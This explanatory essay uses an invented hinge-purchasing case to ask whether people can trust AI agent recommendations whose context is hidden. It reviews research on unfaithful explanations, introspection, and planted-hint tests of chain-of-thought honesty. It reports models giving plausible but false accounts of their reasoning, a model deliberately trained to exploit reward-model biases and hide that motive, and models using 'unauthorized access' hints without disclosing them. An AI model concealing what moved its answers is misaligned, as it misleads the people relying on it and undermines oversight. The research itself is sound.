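# Trusting an AI agent's recommendation when its reasons and context are hidden

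## What goes into an agent's recommendation, and what the recipient sees

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and making choices that nobody asked it about. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford University (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), lists procurement and contract drafting among the jobs that workplace agents now do. The person who acts on an agent's advice (the recipient) may not be the person who ran the agent. The recipient usually sees a conclusion and a few reasons, but little of the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The context can include instructions from the company that runs the agent, notes from old conversations and web pages. Whether the recipient has good grounds for acting on the advice depends on whether the stated reasons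 actually produced it and whether the recipient knows enough about the circumstances to judge those reasons.

The example used throughout is invented. A manager at a furniture factory has to sign a contract for cabinet hinges. A colleague in product design has used an agent to compare three suppliers, and forwards its answer: choose supplier A, because it quotes the lowest price, can deliver by the 30th and holds the safety certificate the factory needs. The manager reads only that sentence, but the following went into it.

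| What shaped the advice | In the invented case | Does the colleague see it? | Does the manager see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the model | "Prefer suppliers in our partner programme" | No | No |
| Memory: facts and preferences from earlier sessions | "Supplier A was easy to deal with", from a job in March | Only on looking it up | No |
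| Interaction history: the colleague's earlier messages | "The 30th would be ideal" | Yes | No |
| Retrieved pages | Supplier A's own product page and an old trade review | Only on opening the links | No |
| Tool results | The price lookup for supplier B failed, so the agent used last year's price | Perhaps, in a log | No |
| Choices made without asking | The agent dropped supplier C because its site lists no prices | Perhaps, in a log | No |
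| The answer and its stated reasons | Supplier A: price, delivery date, certificate | Yes | Yes |

The colleague sees more than the manager, but not everything. In *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, a newsletter commentary, Moore (2026) lists other things that users of commercial agents typically cannot inspect, including which model handled a request, how the software managed the context, what one agent passed to another and what happened when a step failed. Moore argues that a user may be able to audit what an agent produced and still not understand how the system works. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that consumers may never see the options an agent left out. They also found no standard way for developers and operators to disclose conflicts of interest, so nothing would routinely alert the manager to the partner programme.

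### From context to answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The software adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes a second loop around this one. Software assembles the user's messages, retrieved text and tool results into a context, along with the system prompt. Where the model's output is a tool call, the software carries it out and puts the result into the next context. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, has a compact formula for one step, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026) writes it as

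aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

The action aₜ is what the agent does at step t, which may be a tool call or a sentence to the user. π is the model, and I is the system prompt. The observation oₜ is the latest input, such as the colleague's message, a web page or a price, and mₜ is the memory entries the software fetched for this step. The sign ~ means the action is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, so the agent can recommend supplier A on one run and supplier B on the next, given the same context.

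The agent's unprompted choices have no separate symbol because they are earlier draws. Once the agent has dropped supplier C, its later steps run on a context in which only A and B are under discussion. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) measured how much earlier reasoning affects an agent's next action by deleting reasoning from previous turns and comparing 16 continuations sampled with it to 16 sampled without it. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, deleting all the earlier reasoning significantly shifted the next action in 37.9% of turns. Deleting only the passages that a judging model had marked as waste did so in 10.5%. The test found no significant shift in most turns, but 16 samples a side will miss small shifts.

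The model's weights, the numbers set during training, also influence the recommendation but never appear in the context. They hold what Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. If that data contained many articles praising supplier A, the model may lean towards A whatever the colleague types, and nobody could tell why from a log of the conversation.

Conversely, text in the context can have very little effect. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar reports that the company deleted over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations, though individual choices may still have changed. He also describes single requests in which the system prompt, other instruction files and the user gave conflicting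 instructions, for instance on whether to write comments in code. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes giving each instruction a level of authority, so that the higher one should prevail in a conflict. If the operator's preference for partners ranks above the colleague's request for the cheapest hinge, the colleague may get the cheapest hinge that a partner sells, and neither reader of the answer would know that the instructions had conflicted.

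An agent can also lose its own inputs. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that only later turn out to matter. The same guide describes sub-agents, which take on part of a task, may use tens of thousands of tokens, and often return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Suppose a sub-agent researches supplier C and returns only "not suitable". If the manager asks why C was rejected, the model writing the reply does not have the reason in its context, but it can still write a fluent explanation.

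### Two problems with one set of reasons

The manager has been given price, delivery date and certificate as reasons, but these may not be what produced the recommendation. Perhaps the deciding factor was the memory of an easy job in March, and the model wrote "lowest price" because purchasing advice usually reads that way. An explanation consists of the reasons the system states to the reader, and sampling one token after another doesn't guarantee that those reasons produced the recommendation.

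The agent may also report its reasons accurately and still leave the manager unable to judge them. Suppose price did decide the matter, but the price for supplier B was last year's, and the deadline of the 30th was only a passing wish of the colleague's, not a date in the production plan. A manager who knew either fact might well choose B.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. If every explanation listed exactly what moved the choice, the manager would learn that price was decisive, but not that one of the prices was stale, because the model handled the old figure like any other. If the manager instead saw the entire context, including the logs and system prompt, they could find the failed lookup, the March entry and the partner programme. But they still could not tell whether the March entry had affected the choice, because a list of inputs does not show how much each one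 counted. Reading the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer and that users often see only as a summary, would not be enough either, unless that text accurately reported what moved the choice.

The missing context also makes doubt hard to act on. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) considers "twin agents", which answer colleagues on behalf of an absent employee. If an answer seems odd, the agent's picture of the employee may be wrong, the colleague may not know what the employee thinks, or the model may have made something up. The colleague cannot tell which from the message alone. The paper reasons through a design rather than testing people, and the hinge agent does not impersonate anyone, but the manager's position is similar. A strange preference for supplier A could be the colleague's considered view, a misleading note about the colleague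 or a model error, and each would call for a different response.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In the supplier case, an explanation can sound right without reporting what influenced the choice of A, which makes it plausible but not faithful.

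*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of how far a model's explanation can be from what produced its answer. A model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with the options labelled (A) and (B). It answered (B), plausible, and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the labels were swapped, it answered (B) again, which now meant implausible, and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation would seem reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the position of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

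Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models produce plausible explanations more easily than faithful ones because of their training on vast amounts of human writing and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. Raters can tell whether an explanation reads well, but they can't readily tell whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who already understood that reasoning would not need the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues also argue, but have not measured, that the push for plausible explanations may make them less faithful.

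An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a third quality to assess separately. An explanation has utility if it helps people do what they set out to do.

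Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose instead of looking for a single counterexample. In the hinge case, an explanation could omit a minor influence on the wording with little harm, but not the note that decided between A and B.

### Counterfactual influence

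To find out which omissions matter, one can remove an item from the context and run the agent again. The counterfactual influence of an item on a recommendation is

P(recommendation with the item) − P(recommendation without it)

with everything else in the context held fixed. Take the March memory entry, again with invented numbers. In 100 runs with the entry, the agent recommends supplier A 70 times. In 100 runs without it, 30 times. The influence is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way at this number of runs. Of the 70 explanations that accompany a recommendation of A, 5 mention the entry.

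Besides showing that the entry matters on average, these numbers give a minimum for how many individual recommendations depended on it. If we pair each run that has the entry with a run that lacks it but uses the same random draws, and take the counts at face value, at least 40 of the 70 recommendations of Supplier A depended on the entry, because the agent recommended A only 30 times without it. At most 5 of those 40 come with an explanation that mentions the entry. So at least 35 explanations, half of the 70, omit something without which the agent would have recommended a different supplier. In the remaining cases the agent might have picked A anyway, so omitting the entry is less of a fault.

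Nakayashiki (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Lessons from Luck*, using 11 current models. Each of 256 synthetic tasks offered two tools, one with a clearly better record. In the relevant condition, a previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from that failure for its own memory. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run with the full record in its context. The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs with the lesson present and 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place, so the lesson's influence was about 0.11. Replacing the lesson with an irrelevant note is a better control than deleting it, because deletion also changes the length and layout of the context.

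Results varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max's rate of choosing the worse tool rose from 4.3% to 39.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in these conditions. The same lessons had almost no effect (0.2%) when the last run had ended in success, so an item's influence depends on what else the context contains. Some of the effect may also have been reasonable caution, since most of it arose in tasks whose record did not rule out a lasting fault. Each test was a single choice in an artificial setting, so the 11.6% cannot be used to estimate how often agents go wrong in offices.

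Nakayashiki also includes three cases in which a lesson changed the model's choice. In each, the model explained its choice by applying the lesson's advice to switch tools after an error. These explanations appear to give the actual cause. They are still a simple example of the missing-context problem, because a recipient who read one would not learn that the advice was based on a single unlucky run.

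The measure can miss an item's influence. If the partner programme and the March entry are each enough to make the agent recommend A, removing either one changes nothing, and both score zero. Only removing them together would reveal the effect. The measure can also be hard to apply in practice. *Decision-Aware Memory Cards* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide which items an agent's context should include, but does not assume access to the probabilities of models that run on a provider's servers. It relies instead on estimates from simulations, trained ranking models or a language model's judgement of what would have happened. The language model's judgement is an opinion about influence and needs checking against actual reruns. The manager, who has one message from one run and no access to the agent, can neither make such estimates nor check them.

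### When trust is well placed

Well-placed trust means relying on advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice from an AI system is called overreliance. Rejecting good advice also does harm, so being more suspicious of all advice does not help much. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 purchase recommendations are right. A manager who accepts them all makes 20 bad purchases. Rejecting 20 at random would, on average, prevent 4 of those bad purchases but also 16 good ones.

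To do better, the manager needs something that differs between good and bad recommendations. An explanation that reads equally well in both cases does not help and may do harm. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Experience can help in some settings. Andersson and Elmqvist cite earlier research finding that people work well with an AI system when they have learned where it tends to fail, and they point out that this learning requires feedback on whether the system was right. In purchasing, that feedback is incomplete. A manager who signs with supplier A will find out whether A delivers on time, but not how B or C would have done, so a long run of acceptable hinges is weaker evidence for the agent than it seems.

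## A model's account of its arithmetic, and people's accounts of their own choices

Deleting the March entry and rerunning the agent would show the colleague that the entry mattered, but not how the model got from its context to supplier A. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of how a model did one small sum and compared it with the model's own description. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach that method, but the trace showed a different one.

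### 36 + 59 inside the model

The model estimated the size of the sum and computed its last digit in parallel. On one path, components that respond to rough magnitudes combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". On the other, components that respond to last digits combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1 or adds the tens column.

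The model's account is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorised one-digit addition, as most people have. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the sum in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. They found the same components at work, so the model had not switched to the school method there. They think the explanation and the computation differ because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed separately because they helped it produce the right next token.

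Tracing a model's computation through its neurons is difficult because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, introduces a method in which researchers train a replacement model that uses "features" in place of the neurons. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, discard the weak links and group what remains into a diagram.

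The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the diagram on the original model by suppressing or swapping groups of features. In one test, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where predicting the year also involved adding a 6 and a 9. Swapping the 6-plus-9 features for 9-plus-9 features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from that quarter. Even there, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why it drew on some earlier tokens and not others. For a recommendation based on thousands of tokens of context, that could be most of what a reader wants to know. The addition case therefore shows that a model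 can give a fluent, wrong account of how it reached a right answer, but not how often this happens. Other models may not add in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, which also differs from the school method.

### Stockings, detergent and switched photographs

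People also give wrong accounts of how they made a choice. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In a shop, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

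Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the March entry. Students memorised pairs of words and then, in what looked like a separate task, named an example from each of several categories, including detergents. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across all such pairs, memorising the related words doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, a counterfactual influence of 0.10. When the experimenters asked why, students tended to say that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

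Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by consulting a shared theory of what would plausibly cause it, without observing what did. Lindsey and colleagues explain the model's claim that it carried the 1 in roughly the same way. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. Students judged a job applicant from a file whose contents the researchers varied, then rated how much each item had affected their judgements. Other students, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such items would affect someone's judgements. The two groups gave very similar ratings, and neither group's ratings matched the measured effects, except for judgements of the applicant's intelligence.

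Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) dispute this reading of the stockings in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, objecting that position may have been only an indirect cause. If shoppers inspect the pairs from left to right and tend to favour the latest one, someone who says "this pair felt better" may be correctly reporting what moved them. Similarly, the March entry may make the model interpret supplier A's prices more favourably, in which case "price" is an incomplete explanation but not a false one.

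In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three others they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the same question. Participants noticed the switch at once on 13% of these three trials, and on no more than 26% when every form of detection was counted, including suspicions voiced afterwards. On the other switched trials, they explained a choice they had not made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and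 explanations of switched ones, which suggests that a made-up reason is hard to detect by its tone.

### What a person has that a model may lack

People usually remember something of their deliberation. The photograph experiment shows that they do not always consult that memory, but it is often there. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but, for some choices, first interviewed participants to guide them back through how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the switches after an interview and 33% without one.

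During a conversation, a model can also draw on its earlier activations, the numbers it computed while processing previous text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use these activations to judge what they meant to say. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. He then repeated the test, adding the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence. The model now called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for it, much as Johansson and Hall's participants did. Adding the pattern after the filled-in answer had no such effect, so the model's judgment depended partly on its earlier activations,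 not only on the text.

How long this lasts depends on the software. If the software gives the full transcript to the same model, the model will compute much the same activations again, but it won't if the software supplies only a summary or uses a newer model. If the colleague asks months later why the agent chose A, the model may be in about the same position as the students who guessed without seeing the file.

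Commitment is also partly a matter of degree. A buyer who has told the board that they choose on price will find it awkward to pick a more expensive hinge next quarter, so the stated reason starts to guide later choices even if it did not guide the first. An agent's stated reason can also affect its later steps while the reason remains in the context, and the operator can store it as a memory. But a reason given in one run does not commit the agent in separate runs. In the invented test of the March entry, the agent did not recommend supplier A in 30 of the 100 runs with the entry, and it may have given equally confident reasons for choosing another supplier.

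Answerability looks more like a difference in kind. The colleague can lose the manager's confidence, or a job, over a bad recommendation. The model faces no such consequences, and anyone who wants redress must seek it from the colleague or the operator. Even so, having to answer for a decision does not guarantee honest reasons. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People who find out only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did.

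Training can also affect how a model explains itself. Agarwal and colleagues worry that raters reward explanations for reading well. Lindsey and colleagues examined a more extreme case, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it did not disclose the motive when asked. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such verses about 85% of the time. A feature representing the reward models' biases was active in all 100 test prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 without that format. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of starting an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

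The researchers built that model to have a hidden motive, so it is evidence that training can teach concealment, but not that commercial training usually does. People also learn which excuses others will accept, but training changes a model far more directly than approval changes a person, and it affects every copy at once. Training can also improve self-reports if someone can check them and reward the accurate ones.

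### How much of itself a model can report

The first evidence that models know something about themselves came from testing whether they could predict their own responses. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it, and found that each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) objected that this advantage might come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. As Lindsey summarises their results, a model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, and it is most similar to itself. Even a real advantage would not help the manager much, because a model might work out its answer and report it, without any access to why it gives that answer.

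In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about their reasons directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, to imitate 100 imaginary decision-makers, each choosing within one category, such as condos or refrigerators. Each decision-maker weighed five attributes of the options, using random weights that never appeared in the training data. The researchers inferred the models' learned weights from 5,000 new choices and separately asked the models to report their weights. The correlation between reported and inferred weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without this training reported weights that hardly correlated with the learned ones (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people want in a condo does not explain the result.

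A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers left out of that training. For choices in which nobody had instilled any weights, they rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70. The best comparable figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80, so Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism does not hold for every kind of choice. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because learning the weights may also have taught the models to describe them. If a model reported how much price counts in general, the manager still would not know whether price decided this contract.

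In another set of experiments, Lindsey set a stricter standard for a model's reports about its internal states. A report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. The report should also rest on some internal recognition of the state, which he could test only indirectly. He inserted the activation pattern for a word into the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had otherwise mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one.

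So the model failed most of the time. After Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the injected concept. This test is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows what to ask about. Opus 4.1 is no longer a current model, and Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve.

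Later work has complicated the result. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hahami and colleagues in which injections biased models towards answering yes, which would inflate the results of any yes-or-no test. Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for this bias with unrelated questions and found none, so the problem may depend on the model. The paper also cites Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

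Rubin and colleagues ran their own experiment to test how hard such reporting is. They disturbed a model's activations during one of nine short sentences and asked it which sentence it was, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for the answer in the activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the disturbance came a few layers later. The probe did better than chance on an untrained network (37.2%). The disturbance evidently leaves a mark that is easy to read, and Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could report it without any wider access to its computation.

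In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the boundary between what a model can and can't report. For each word in the vocabulary, they computed the activation pattern that on average makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They used these patterns to split the model's representation of a concept into a reportable part and a remainder. The reportable part made up only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in a different one before it answered. Swapping the reportable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Hugging Face's tutorial *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

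The part of a model's processing that it cannot report still affects what it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test with a passage in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the reportable part, the model named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Yet when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. If the March entry led the agent to recommend supplier A through a similarly automatic route, the agent might be unable to mention the entry, even if its designers wanted it to. None of these experiments tested that directly, because none asked a model to trace a recommendation back to one note in a long context.

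### Acting on another's word

Whatever the agent can report about itself, the manager has only its word, forwarded by a colleague. Philosophers call what we learn from others' word testimony, and most agree that it can give knowledge. People know their own dates of birth that way. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring to those who have done the work is often more rational than thinking for oneself. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the experiment alone. So signing on the strength of someone else's comparison is not inherently careless of the manager.

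Understanding is harder to pass on. Duncan Pritchard's standard example is a child who learns from a parent that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child knows why it burned down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, including explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but different case. Hills is writing about morality, but the test also suits purchasing well. The manager can repeat the agent's "price, date, certificate", but those reasons don't show how far behind supplier B was, which the manager needs to know if supplier A then raises its price by 5%.

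Kenneth Boyd argues in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that testimony can sometimes transmit understanding when the listener already has the right background. A manager who has bought hinges for twenty years may need only one sentence to understand the whole comparison. But the manager can't know the facts of this case from experience, such as the failed price lookup, and might even assume that everything went as usual and become more confident than the evidence allows.

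Some philosophers also hold that trust in testimony depends on the speaker. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a listener should monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence. A manager may have learned to do that with a colleague, but probably not with an agent whose wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. By forwarding the agent's answer without comment, the colleague may seem to vouch for a comparison they never made, and the manager would then be relying on an assurance that nobody meant to give.

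How much this matters depends on whether the manager can check the reasons and whether they settle the question. The model's account of carrying the 1 misdescribes its own computation, but it correctly shows that 36 + 59 is 95, so anyone who follows it can accept the answer without trusting the model. The manager can also look up Supplier A's certificate. But a low price, a delivery date and a certificate do not by themselves establish that A is the right choice. Someone has to decide how much each counts and whether anything is missing, and a manager who leaves that to the agent depends on whatever influenced its judgement, including the March entry. A small trial order, with a second supplier in reserve, would limit the harm from a bad recommendation. Under a three-year contract, the manager might not discover a bad comparison until it was expensive to undo.

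## Planted hints: how often reasoning models report what swayed them

In the invented test of the March entry, only 5 of the 70 explanations for choosing supplier A mentioned it. Researchers test real models the same way. They plant a hint in the context, check whether the answer changes, and count how many explanations mention the hint. Most recent tests use reasoning models, because an influence that the final answer omits may still appear in the chain of thought.

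### How the test works

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. In a fresh session, they ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, say D. The hint may be a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, or made-up metadata that lists D as correct. They keep only the cases where the model switches to D. For each one, a judge, usually another model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it reports the hint's influence. The score is the share of these cases where the judge decides that it does, and researchers treat this score as a measure of faithfulness.

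Some of those answers would have moved to D without a hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the best-known version of the test in 2025, correct for this by counting how often the answer moves to an option that nobody hinted at. Their corrected score is

F / (1 − q / ((n − 2)p))

where F is the uncorrected score, p is the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, q is the share on which it moved to some other option, and n is the number of options.

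Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, it changes 300 answers to the hinted option and 40 to one of the other two options. If chance changes fall evenly, about 20 of the 300 would have moved to the hinted option anyway, so the hint caused about 280 of these changes. The model mentions the hint in its chain of thought in 84 of the 300 cases. The uncorrected score is 84/300, or 28%, and the corrected score is 84/280, or 30%.

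Chance changes in a model's answer are not always spread evenly across the options. If the hint gives the right answer to a question the model first got wrong, the model may reach that answer on a second try without relying on the hint, and the test would then count a sound explanation as unfaithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a stricter design in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It used maths problems with no options to guess from, and kept only those the model had got wrong in all ten tries.

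### Results from 2023 and 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models were common. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

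Chen and colleagues tested two early reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Anthropic's summary of their paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. One hint, more worrying than a professor's opinion, told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it. For this kind of hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

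The team also tried to raise the rate through training. They rewarded Claude for right answers to hard maths and programming problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its chain of thought would put more of its real reasons there. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The team then rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time but, in most of the set-ups, mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a hint points to fish as the answer to a question about what increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

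These results come from two early-2025 models tested on contrived quizzes, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than their predecessors did, so these results don't show that reasoning models are worse in this respect.

### Twelve open models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test used six kinds of hint and took 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model acknowledged the hint in those cases. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted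 this share better than its size did.

The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already given a particular answer, and next lowest, at 53.9%, for hints that appealed to a professor's authority. In the hinge case, a consistency hint would be like the agent sticking with supplier A because it had favoured A earlier in the conversation.

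All these hints steered the models to wrong answers, so they may be easier to notice than the influences on an ordinary recommendation. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an agent may be least likely to mention the notes that fit its other reasons. The March entry could be one of those, because "easy to deal with" agrees with everything else in the case for supplier A.

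### The thinking text and the answer

A mention of the hint in the chain of thought helps the manager only if it also appears in the answer. In a separate keyword count on his runs, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined this gap case by case across 10,506 responses in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer.

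| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93.0% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the keywords appeared in the thinking text alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models were fairly open about following a professor, mentioning it in both the thinking text and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint involved unauthorized or leaked information, they mentioned it in the thinking text alone in 62.7% of cases.

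Keyword matching is a crude measure because it counts accidental matches and misses paraphrases, in both thinking texts and answers. The keywords include "source" for the metadata hint and "sequence" for the visual pattern hint, and either word could easily appear in a long text about something else. Accidental matches are more likely in thinking texts, which often run to thousands of tokens, than in short answers. Such matches can hardly explain why one model has a gap of 93 points and another a much smaller one, but they make the overall figure of 55.4% uncertain.

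Young suggests that the gap comes from training rather than deliberate deception. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model may learn to omit a hint when mentioning it would look suspicious and include it when it helps with the problem. He did not test this. A more innocent possibility is that the models have learned to give short answers that omit most of the thinking text, relevant or not. The manager would miss the March entry in either case.

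### Asking the model directly

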